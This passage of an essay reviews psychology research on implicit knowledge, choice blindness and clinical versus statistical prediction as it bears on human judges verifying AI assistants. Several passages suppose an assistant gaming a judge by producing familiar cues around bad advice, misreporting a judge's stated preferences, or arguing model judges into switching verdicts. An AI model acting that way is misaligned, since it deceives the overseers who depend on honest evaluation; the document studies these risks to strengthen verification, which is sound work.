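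In the third experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau asked some students whether they recognized individual pairs, then used the answers to simulate judgments of whole strings. The simulated judgments were enough to account for how well other students had done on the standard test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for their performance on whole strings.

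The dispute is partly about what the participants were supposed to state. They could not state the grammar, but if they were relying on something else, that failure shows little about whether they could report what they relied on. The method of asking also matters. Perruchet and Pacteau argue that a recognition test detects conscious knowledge far better than an open request for an explanation. Someone may be unable to list the permitted pairs and still recognize each one when shown it.

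In an earlier experiment by Donelson Dulany and colleagues, which Perruchet and Pacteau describe, participants underlined the part of a string that made it grammatical or crossed out the part that made it ungrammatical. These marks predicted their judgments well. The woman with the two replies could use the same method, crossing out "only a truly good son would do this" without knowing what rule it breaks. A tester would learn more from her mark than from a bare verdict, but the mark would still be ambiguous. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may object to T anywhere, to T in fourth place, or to the pair RT.

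The experiment with misplaced pairs is the most worrying for verification. A judge can do well on ordinary cases by using a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, and neither she nor anyone else may notice until one appears without the other. A judge who reads many replies from an assistant may in effect be checking for a warm opening and a sensible caveat. An assistant that learned to produce both could pass with bad advice in between. To find out whether a judge relies on such cues, a tester would have to include replies that have the familiar pieces but are wrong as a whole.

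### What chick sexers could not explain

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching. Professional chick sexers do this by looking at the bead, a structure about the size of a pinhead, and they often cannot say how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) notes that such remarks interest philosophers because they seem to describe knowledge without a justification.

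Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find the justification. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in a set of pictures. They saw a simple difference in shape there. The male bead bulged outward, while the female one was flat or curved inward. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

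They then put the rule into a page of instructions that took about a minute to read. Novices sorted 18 pictures, read the page, and sorted the same pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also sorted the pictures.

| | Average over the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
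| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice with the pictures does not explain the improvement. In a comparison group that received no instructions, accuracy fell from 59% to 54% on the second attempt.

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the rule captured much of how the professionals judged, including their errors. All five professionals misclassified one female whose bead looked convex in the photograph.

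A minute of reading did not make the novices better at sexing chicks than people with decades of experience. The pictures had been made to show rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. Professionals reported more than 99% accuracy at work. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their novices could match this, since the job also takes skilled hands.

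The study still shows that "I can't say how I do it" may mean only that nobody has found the words yet. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but they had not turned this into a short instruction that told a beginner where to look. Someone else had to do that, and Carlson then recognized the instruction as correct. This is some reason to think that the woman with the two replies could recognize the right rule if someone showed it to her.

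Some of the sexers' skill may be harder to put into words. They said they had spent years learning unusual types, and one had heard that there were more than a thousand for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that sexers match these to examples they remember, and thought an album of labeled pictures would help. Such an album would pass on the knowledge without reducing it to a rule. A judge of AI systems could likewise keep a file of difficult replies and her verdicts on them.

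Horsey argues that judgments that feel immediate usually rest on separate cues that people cannot observe in themselves. When researchers asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. This suggests that fluent readers convert letters into sounds without noticing, even though they feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Similarly, experienced bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its jizz. One group saw a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognized, until it came close and turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. An overall impression can depend heavily on one cue, and the person may not know which.

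Finding a rule for sexing chicks was easier than finding one for values, because a tester can check the rule against the chick's actual sex. For the woman, a tester can only check whether a proposed rule predicts her verdicts on replies she has not yet seen. Accurate predictions would show that the rule describes her judgments, but not that her judgments are sound.

### Interviewing for what people leave out

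Psychologists have methods for eliciting knowledge that people do not volunteer. In a think-aloud protocol, a person says whatever passes through their mind while doing a task, without trying to explain it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change it. But the method captures only thoughts the person has in words, so a chick sexer who looks at a chick for half a second has little to report.

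Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly interviews, for finding out what an expert notices and decides. The interviewer often starts with a real case and goes through it several times, asking what the expert saw, what else they considered and what a beginner would have missed. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this approach with nurses who could sense that a premature baby was developing an infection. The researchers obtained a list of specific signs, some of which were not in the medical literature at the time.

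An interviewer could use the same approach with the woman, changing one detail at a time. The interviewer could ask whether the compliment would still bother her if the man had already left his job, or if he had asked whether he was doing the right thing. If she has no objection once the decision is final, the problem is probably pressure, and the interviewer has a rule to test on new replies. The woman only has to keep judging replies, which she is good at, without thinking of the rule herself.

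Studies of surgeons give some idea of how much people leave out when they explain a skill unaided. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck, then compared what they said with a full list of steps. The surgeons omitted on average 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% when the interviewer used cognitive task analysis. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) similarly found that surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions when they described a procedure on an artery in the leg without help.

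These samples are tiny, and a surgical procedure has a sequence of steps, unlike a judgment about a reply. The estimates may also be too low, because the full list came from interviews with surgeons, so anything they all relied on but none mentioned would not count as an omission. Still, people left out decisions more often than actions. This is relevant to anyone who asks a judge to write down her values, because a list of values is mostly about how to decide.

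Even people who can state their requirements need time to do it. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to write rubrics for long professional documents. The rubric for summarizing a legal case took more than ten hours of expert effort, even though lawyers already have professional standards for what such a summary should contain.

### Standards that change during grading

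An interviewer can draw out a standard only if the judge already has one. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were using a tool to set up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed standards to grade the outputs, but they worked out those standards by grading, which the paper calls criteria drift. When they saw a new kind of bad output, they wanted to add a requirement. They also reinterpreted existing requirements to fit what the model tended to do.

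Adding a requirement can be a sign of progress. The woman might not have thought about compliments that pressure people until she read one. If her standard becomes clearer at the thirtieth reply, she can regrade the first twenty-nine.

Reinterpreting a requirement to suit the model is more dangerous in verification, because the agent under test then helps set the standard it has to meet. A judge who reads a hundred slightly flattering replies may come to see slight flattery as normal. One precaution is for her to work out her standard on replies from several other agents, and record some verdicts, before she sees any from the agent she is testing. If she later wants to change the standard, she can check whether the change also makes sense for the earlier replies.

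### What a crowd could put into words

CoVal, which Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026, is the largest direct comparison in this area of people's choices with their stated reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests on which people's values differ, such as a parent asking for help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay. Participants ranked four replies to each request before seeing six possible rubric items, which they rated from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this). They could also write and rate their own items. Ranking first suits people who work out their standards by judging, but the six items they were shown may have influenced what they wrote.

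Some of the written items show how hard the task was. The researchers removed entries like "+1" and "I like this", contradictory ones such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", and "No resignation form updated", which presumably made sense to the person who wrote it. After cleaning, 986 requests and around 15,000 items remained.

The published results come in two forms. The full version keeps all the usable items, about 15 per request, including ones that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one item is that the reply should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version merges similar items and keeps up to four that people rated highly and that do not conflict.

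A reply's score depends on which items it satisfies. In the core version, every item counts equally. In the full version, each item is worth its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An item that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 12 points, while an item rated 6 only by the person who wrote it adds 6. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score.

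To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order for each request, the full version's scores agreed with that order on 75% of pairs, and the core version's on 76%.

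The two figures differ because people disagree with each other. Suppose 100 people compare two replies and 70 prefer the first. If the first reply also has the higher score, the score matches the crowd's order completely, but it matches only 70 of the 100 individual choices. No score that ranks the replies the same way for everyone could do better on that pair. If every pair split 70 to 30 and the score picked the crowd's favorite three times in four, it would match individual choices at a rate of

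0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60.

This example is only an illustration, because the real splits varied from pair to pair, but it shows that the two results are consistent. In the example, two people chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time, so a score that matches individuals 60% of the time would predict a person's choice about as well as another randomly chosen person's choice would.

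The 60% and 75% figures don't measure how much of their preferences people can put into words. The 60% figure reflects disagreement as well as anything people failed to say. The 75% figure describes an average, in which reasons peculiar to one person tend to cancel out. The scores did about equally well for people who had helped write the items and people who had never seen them, so they seem to capture what the participants had in common.

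The 75% may also depend on which replies people compared. One of the three replies to each request was a rewrite that added rubric items, so the test partly measured whether people liked replies that satisfied those items. Agreement with the crowd's order was lower for the four replies in the original study, at 61% for the full version and 58% for the core. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the sets of replies differed. But the lower figures come from replies that nobody had rewritten to fit the rubric, so a tester judging an agent's ordinary behavior should take them seriously.

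The core version, with about four items, did as well as the full version, with about 15, and the two ranked pairs of replies the same way about 90% of the time. Perhaps a few broad requirements cover most of what people can say about a reply, or the full version's extra items may contain useful information that its conflicts and scoring formula obscure. In both versions, the scores were most reliable when the difference between two replies was large, and only slightly better than chance when it was small.

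The written items revealed things that rankings alone would not. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored higher than the chat version on the parent's request. The items suggest this was because only the reasoning version encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and supplied a short script. That is more specific than length or confidence, which someone might guess from the two replies. Someone who thinks an assistant should not encourage parents to express unconditional love can remove that item and see whether the order changes. In another comparison, of five models, an internal version of GPT-5 that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. This is modest evidence that stated values can expose a known difference between agents.

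CoVal does not show how much of her own preferences a judge can state. To find out, researchers would need to score replies using only her items, compare the scores with her later choices, and check how often she makes the same choice when she sees the same replies again. If she repeats 90% of her choices but her items predict only 65%, much of what guides her is missing from the items. A statistical model fitted to her choices might recover some of it.

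### Practice with feedback

People can judge well without being able to state a rule, but the best evidence for this comes from skills learned through practice with feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied successful experts, agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues and the person has had prolonged practice with good feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

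Chick sexers meet both conditions. Biederman and Shiffrar report that trainees worked on live birds and experts checked the results. When professionals disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to look at its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 99% accuracy, a sexer earned 64 cents per hundred birds, and at 95% they owed the hatchery 80 cents. These penalties gave sexers good reason to pay attention to feedback, and they got a lot of it because they handled about a million birds a year.

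Nobody corrected the people in the grammar experiments as they sorted the new strings, but they had already studied examples that the experimenter guaranteed were grammatical. Learning this way still requires someone who knows which examples are right.

The woman with the two replies has neither a teacher nor an answer key. After giving her verdict, she does not hear whether the man left his job or later felt that the assistant had pushed him into it. If she judges 10,000 replies this way, she will be faster and probably more confident, but may not be more accurate. Other judges can tell her that they disagree, but they may have no better feedback than she does.

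The feedback that does arrive exposes some kinds of mistake more often than others. When chick sexers were unsure, some classified the bird as male to hide a possible mistake. A male kept among the hens grows a comb within weeks, while a female thrown out with the males is unlikely to be missed. Similarly, if judges accept a misaligned AI agent, somebody may eventually notice the harm and trace it back to them, but if they reject an aligned one, it does not go into use and they never find out that it would have behaved well.

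Developers can supply some of the missing feedback by giving judges a mix of agents with and without planted faults, then telling them after they have judged which agents had faults. The judges would learn to detect those faults but, like the sexers, could still struggle with kinds of fault they had rarely seen. For values that concern only the judge's own life, experience can also provide feedback. Someone who approves a self-driving car after watching ten short clips can ride in it for a month and find out whether she still likes the way it drives.

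## How well people know their own preferences

Brown and colleagues' test uses a judge's choices as its answer key, so it assumes that she knows her own preferences even without feedback. But if she would have chosen the other reply had it been on the other side of the screen, the key reflects where the replies appeared as well as her values.

### Reasons that miss the cause

In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

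People also credited things that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

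A third study is closer to judging an AI system. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The first group said that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him, but apparently their dislike of him had made them find his accent and appearance irritating. A judge who dislikes an assistant's tone could mark down its advice, then sincerely report that the advice was the problem.

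Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A test built on choices can still work when people are wrong about their reasons, because it doesn't use those reasons. It is more vulnerable to the position effect, which changed the choices themselves. But the stockings were identical, and position would presumably matter less if one pair had a hole in it.

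People report their preferences much more accurately when they choose between options with clearly labeled features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, each with nine listed attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers inferred each person's weights from the choices, then compared them with the weights the person reported. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy guessed the weights less well, so the choosers seem to have known something about their weights beyond what their choices showed. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

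About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 after excluding those people. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The woman with the two replies has no list of attributes, so she would first have to discover that "praise that puts pressure on a decision" is one. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that if somebody found the right attributes for her, she might be able to say fairly accurately how much each one matters.

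### Choices that people did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). The rest of the time, they seemed to accept the face they had rejected and explained why they had picked it, which the researchers called choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a later experiment, found that people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards.

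*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the test from preferences between strangers' faces, which are barely values, to moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and handed them a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated issues in the news. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When the participant turned the page over, the strip of paper carrying this statement stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off. This uncovered a statement that such monitoring ought to be permitted, with the participant's original rating still beside it. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed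 in this way.

Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time, and 69% of them accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Many of these opinions were at least moderately strong. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed reversals more often when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

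Hall and colleagues considered the possibility that people who accept a reversal had no real attitude in the first place. They were reluctant to conclude this, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no settled view on the most visible moral issues of the day, and it would discredit a great many surveys. Those implications don't make the conclusion false, however. On a question such as the rights and wrongs of a distant war, some people may well have formed an opinion only when they were surveyed.

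### Swapped verdicts on AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the kind of comparison people make when they judge AI systems. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of replies from an AI assistant and chose the better reply in each pair. After some pairs, the next page showed a single reply, labeled as the one the participant had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected, though nine of them described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

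One person compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained a link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu sorted the justifications by which reply they described, using language models as raters and then checking their work by hand.

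| What the justification did | Swaps (of 200) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the reply the person had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Described the reply on the page | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Could have been about either reply | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

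The 91% is less alarming because 69 of the justifications still followed the original choice, even though the participants were looking at the reply they had rejected. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. The participants may also have written from memory without rereading a page they assumed was correct. Either way, their first choice still influenced what they wrote. Only 42 of the 200 swaps, or 21%, produced clear evidence that someone had adopted reasons for the reply they had rejected. The 71 vague justifications are hard to interpret, because a bored participant might write "Good response" about any reply.

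Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, so a developer who collected these choices would have received the original ones. The study therefore does not show that 91% of people's recorded choices are wrong. Measuring how often people's choices change would require showing them the same pairs again later, which Wu leaves to future work.

Wu also tested whether model judges would be more dependable. Fifteen language models each chose between two replies and gave reasons, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In some cases, the models seem to have rejected it by looking up their earlier answer in the conversation. When the models first answered without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% and three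 other models also did significantly worse, while six still rejected nearly all the false statements.

The models changed their choices much more easily under pressure. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But a developer who replaces human judges with models should check for the same weakness, particularly if the agent being tested can argue with the judge.

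### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Even if only some of people's choices are unstable, training on those choices could spoil a reward model. To measure the effect, Wu took about 160,000 pairs of replies, each labeled with the reply somebody had preferred, and reversed a share of the labels at random. Wu then trained two reward models on this data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

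Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is how much higher that score is on average. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's did when about 33% were wrong. Accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

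The formula behind these models explains part of the difference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which fits a score gap of about 2.2. If someone then reverses a fifth of the labels at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, which fits a gap of about 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A is still ahead, so accuracy is unchanged. With unlimited data, the order would stay the same at any rate of random errors below one half.

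Real data are limited, and the order of some pairs did change. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

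Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because labels reversed at that rate contain no information. But the scores from the reward model trained on those labels kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so anyone relying on them would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

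Errors on close calls did far more damage than errors on clear ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (the clear cases) or those with the smallest (the close calls). Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, while most of it survived when the clear cases were reversed. The smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently after the close calls were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear cases were.

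Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. Each training pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the reply marked as worse. If the model is already 95% sure of the right reply, a correct label has a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an even pair. Wrong labels on close calls therefore reverse the most useful training signals. Wu did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete, because a wrong label on the clear pair would have a strength of 0.95. The model may recover from those mistakes because many other pairs cover the obvious rules, such as not insulting the user, while few cover any particular fine distinction.

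People are also least sure of their preferences when two options are close, so the most damaging errors are probably the most common. A verification test can avoid some of these errors by dropping questions where the estimated gap between the options is small, as Brown and colleagues' procedure does, but it then checks the agent only on larger differences.

### Noticing a swap and saying so

Someone who does not object when their choice is swapped may still know what they chose. Grassi and colleagues tested this with 41 people, who looked at 30 pairs of photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had been rated more beautiful. Eight times, the computer showed the wrong photograph as their choice, for five seconds each time, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

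Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils had widened at these unreported swaps as well. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and nine of the ten people who never objected said they had assumed the false results were part of the experiment. Most of those ten had made up reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen, though they knew they had not picked it.

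The results were less clear in a second experiment, in which 23 people compared black-and-white faces. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. But they also failed to identify about half of the swaps they *had* reported, so they probably noticed many other unreported swaps and then forgot them. Their pupils again widened at unreported swaps.

| Study | What people judged | Swaps reported at the time |
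|---|---|---|
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues | Faces, with sleight of hand | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral issues in the news | 49% |
| Wu | AI replies | 9% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs on a computer | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a computer | 60% |

These figures range from 9% to 60%, which is a good reason not to treat any of them as a measure of how well people know their preferences. Unspoken detection matters a great deal for verification, although Wu argues that it makes no practical difference because developers collect choices, not pupil measurements. A judge who knows what she prefers but is too polite to complain needs a button for reporting mistakes, which wouldn't help a judge who has no settled preference and so cannot supply a standard to check the agent against.

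Wu's participants also had little reason to care which reply they chose, since the replies were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the choice. Many pairs may not have had a clearly better reply, as participants matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people were much better at noticing changes when they knew the subject. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost every altered answer.

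It is less clear that raising the stakes alone helps. The chance to win a voucher made no difference in the photograph experiment, though most participants were already highly motivated. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that adolescents reported 11% of swaps when the choice was relevant to them and 10% when it was not.

The evidence that people are more likely to notice swaps when their preferences are strong is more consistent. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, and reversals of extreme moral ratings were noticed more often. The moral questionnaire exaggerates this effect somewhat, because reversing a 9 turns it into a 1 while reversing a 6 turns it only into a 4, and a bigger change is easier to spot however strong the opinion.

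A false record can also change what people want. Wu cites studies in which people came to prefer faces they had been led to believe they chose, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Grassi and colleagues suspect that many of these people had been nearly indifferent and knowingly changed their minds. Even if so, the effect would still be a problem for a test. An assistant that wrongly tells a judge "you said you like frank advice" could cause the judge to start liking it. Testers should therefore store a judge's choices where the agent cannot alter or summarize them.

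### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

An older line of research gives some reason to be careful about asking people to explain themselves before they choose, as a way to steady their preferences. Wu recommends similar procedures, in which people state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who wrote about something unrelated, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Both the students who analyzed their reasons and those who rated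 every attribute of every course made choices further from expert opinion.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with how much the person enjoyed it. They also suggest that rating every attribute makes the options look more alike. Both effects could impair the judgment of someone with implicit values. If the woman has to give a reason before choosing between the two replies, she may settle on "assistants should say nothing false" and prefer the reply with the compliment, since it contains no falsehood and is friendlier.

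One weakness of the jam study is that most students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for their opinions of any, so they may have been describing faded memories. The MIT Press Reader cites a footnote about five students who gave their reasons right after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five is too few to settle anything. Agreement with experts is also a questionable criterion, because a student who disagrees with an expert about jam is not necessarily wrong about which jam they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons does not in itself show that anything went wrong.

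A bolder claim from the same tradition, that people choose better when they do not think, has failed to replicate. In one well-known experiment, people picked the best of four imaginary cars 60% of the time after doing puzzles that distracted them, but only 25% of the time after thinking the choice over. Many researchers could not reproduce this, and a study of almost 400 people found that about 60% picked the best option regardless of how they made the choice. These replications do not directly test whether writing down reasons distorts a preference, so the jam result remains suggestive evidence from fairly small studies. Asking for the choice first and the reasons afterwards, as CoVal did, is an easy precaution.

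### Choices that can stand for values

To find out which of a judge's preferences are settled, a tester can show her the same two replies some weeks later with their positions switched. If she was only choosing the reply on the right, she will now contradict her first answer, and the tester can drop the question. Secretly swapping the reply she chose for the one she rejected would be a poor way to test her, because she may notice and say nothing, or change her mind to match the swap.

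Repeating questions also removes most careless errors. In the earlier six-question test, each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, so the test had a 26% chance of containing a mistake. If she answers every question twice, her two answers will match about 90% of the time. Only about 0.3% of the matching answers will be wrong, so a test of six such questions has less than a 2% chance of containing a mistake. This assumes that she has forgotten her first answers and that her errors are independent. Repetition doesn't correct a steady bias, such as a weakness for confident prose.

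People's answers can also become more consistent during the questioning. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a study by Shiell and colleagues in which 92 Australians put values on states of ill health three times in five weeks. The researchers found some evidence that individual answers varied less with repetition, and suggested that people came to recognize their values by taking part. The same pattern would appear if people had invented a value the first time and then stuck to it.

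A judge can verify an agent even against a value she invented, as long as she settles on it before she encounters the agent. But she should know that the value is new.

A judge's choices are most likely to express values she already had if the subject is familiar, the options differ greatly, she feels confident, and she chooses the same way on another day. The woman's objection to the compliment could well meet these conditions, since most people have known someone who used praise to pressure them. Her opinion on how firmly an assistant should recommend unpaid leave may not meet them. If she prefers a gentle suggestion in March and a firm one in April, an agent should not fail for giving either.

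## Combining the evidence by impression or by formula

Suppose the woman has dropped every question on which her choices were unsettled, and has read forty replies from one assistant. Thirty-six seemed good and four troubled her, and she still has to turn these impressions into a single verdict on the assistant. She already did something similar within each reply, as when she weighed a useful question about unpaid leave against a compliment that put pressure on the man.

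The psychologist Paul Meehl examined how people combine evidence in a 1954 book. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with putting the question at the center of applied psychology. Meehl separated the kind of evidence people have from the way they combine it. A psychologist can combine exact test scores by judgment, or put vague impressions from an interview into a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that a nurse's note calling a patient "withdrawn" can go into a formula like any other fact.

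They describe a scale from 1941 for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, some of them very subjective, such as whether a patient had what Freudians called an anal or an oral character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, who made overall predictions at a conference, were correct for 52% and 49% of these groups.

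This is encouraging for someone with implicit values. The woman can still judge by feel whether a compliment puts pressure on someone, and use a formula only to combine her judgments.

### Judges against formulas

In one of the first comparisons, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois prisoners and counted how many favored success on parole. Pollock quotes the results in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. They also skipped an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone. If the psychiatrists had been judging AI agents with the same accuracy, their acceptances would have been slightly more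 reliable than the count's, but a larger share of their rejections would have been wrong.

In another early study, counselors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They interviewed each student and had test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A clerk predicted the same grades from only two numbers, the student's high school rank and an aptitude score. For the women, the counselors' predictions correlated 0.69 with the actual grades and the clerk's correlated 0.70. For the men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45.

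Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the judges or more accurate. He was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis. He wanted further research on which situations suited each method.

Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies. To be included, a study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, involve predictions about health or human behavior, and give accuracy figures for both methods on the same people. One method could have more information than the other, but the formula never had more than the judges, and in most studies it had less. Grove and Meehl also left out comparisons in which only the judges could decline to predict the difficult cases.

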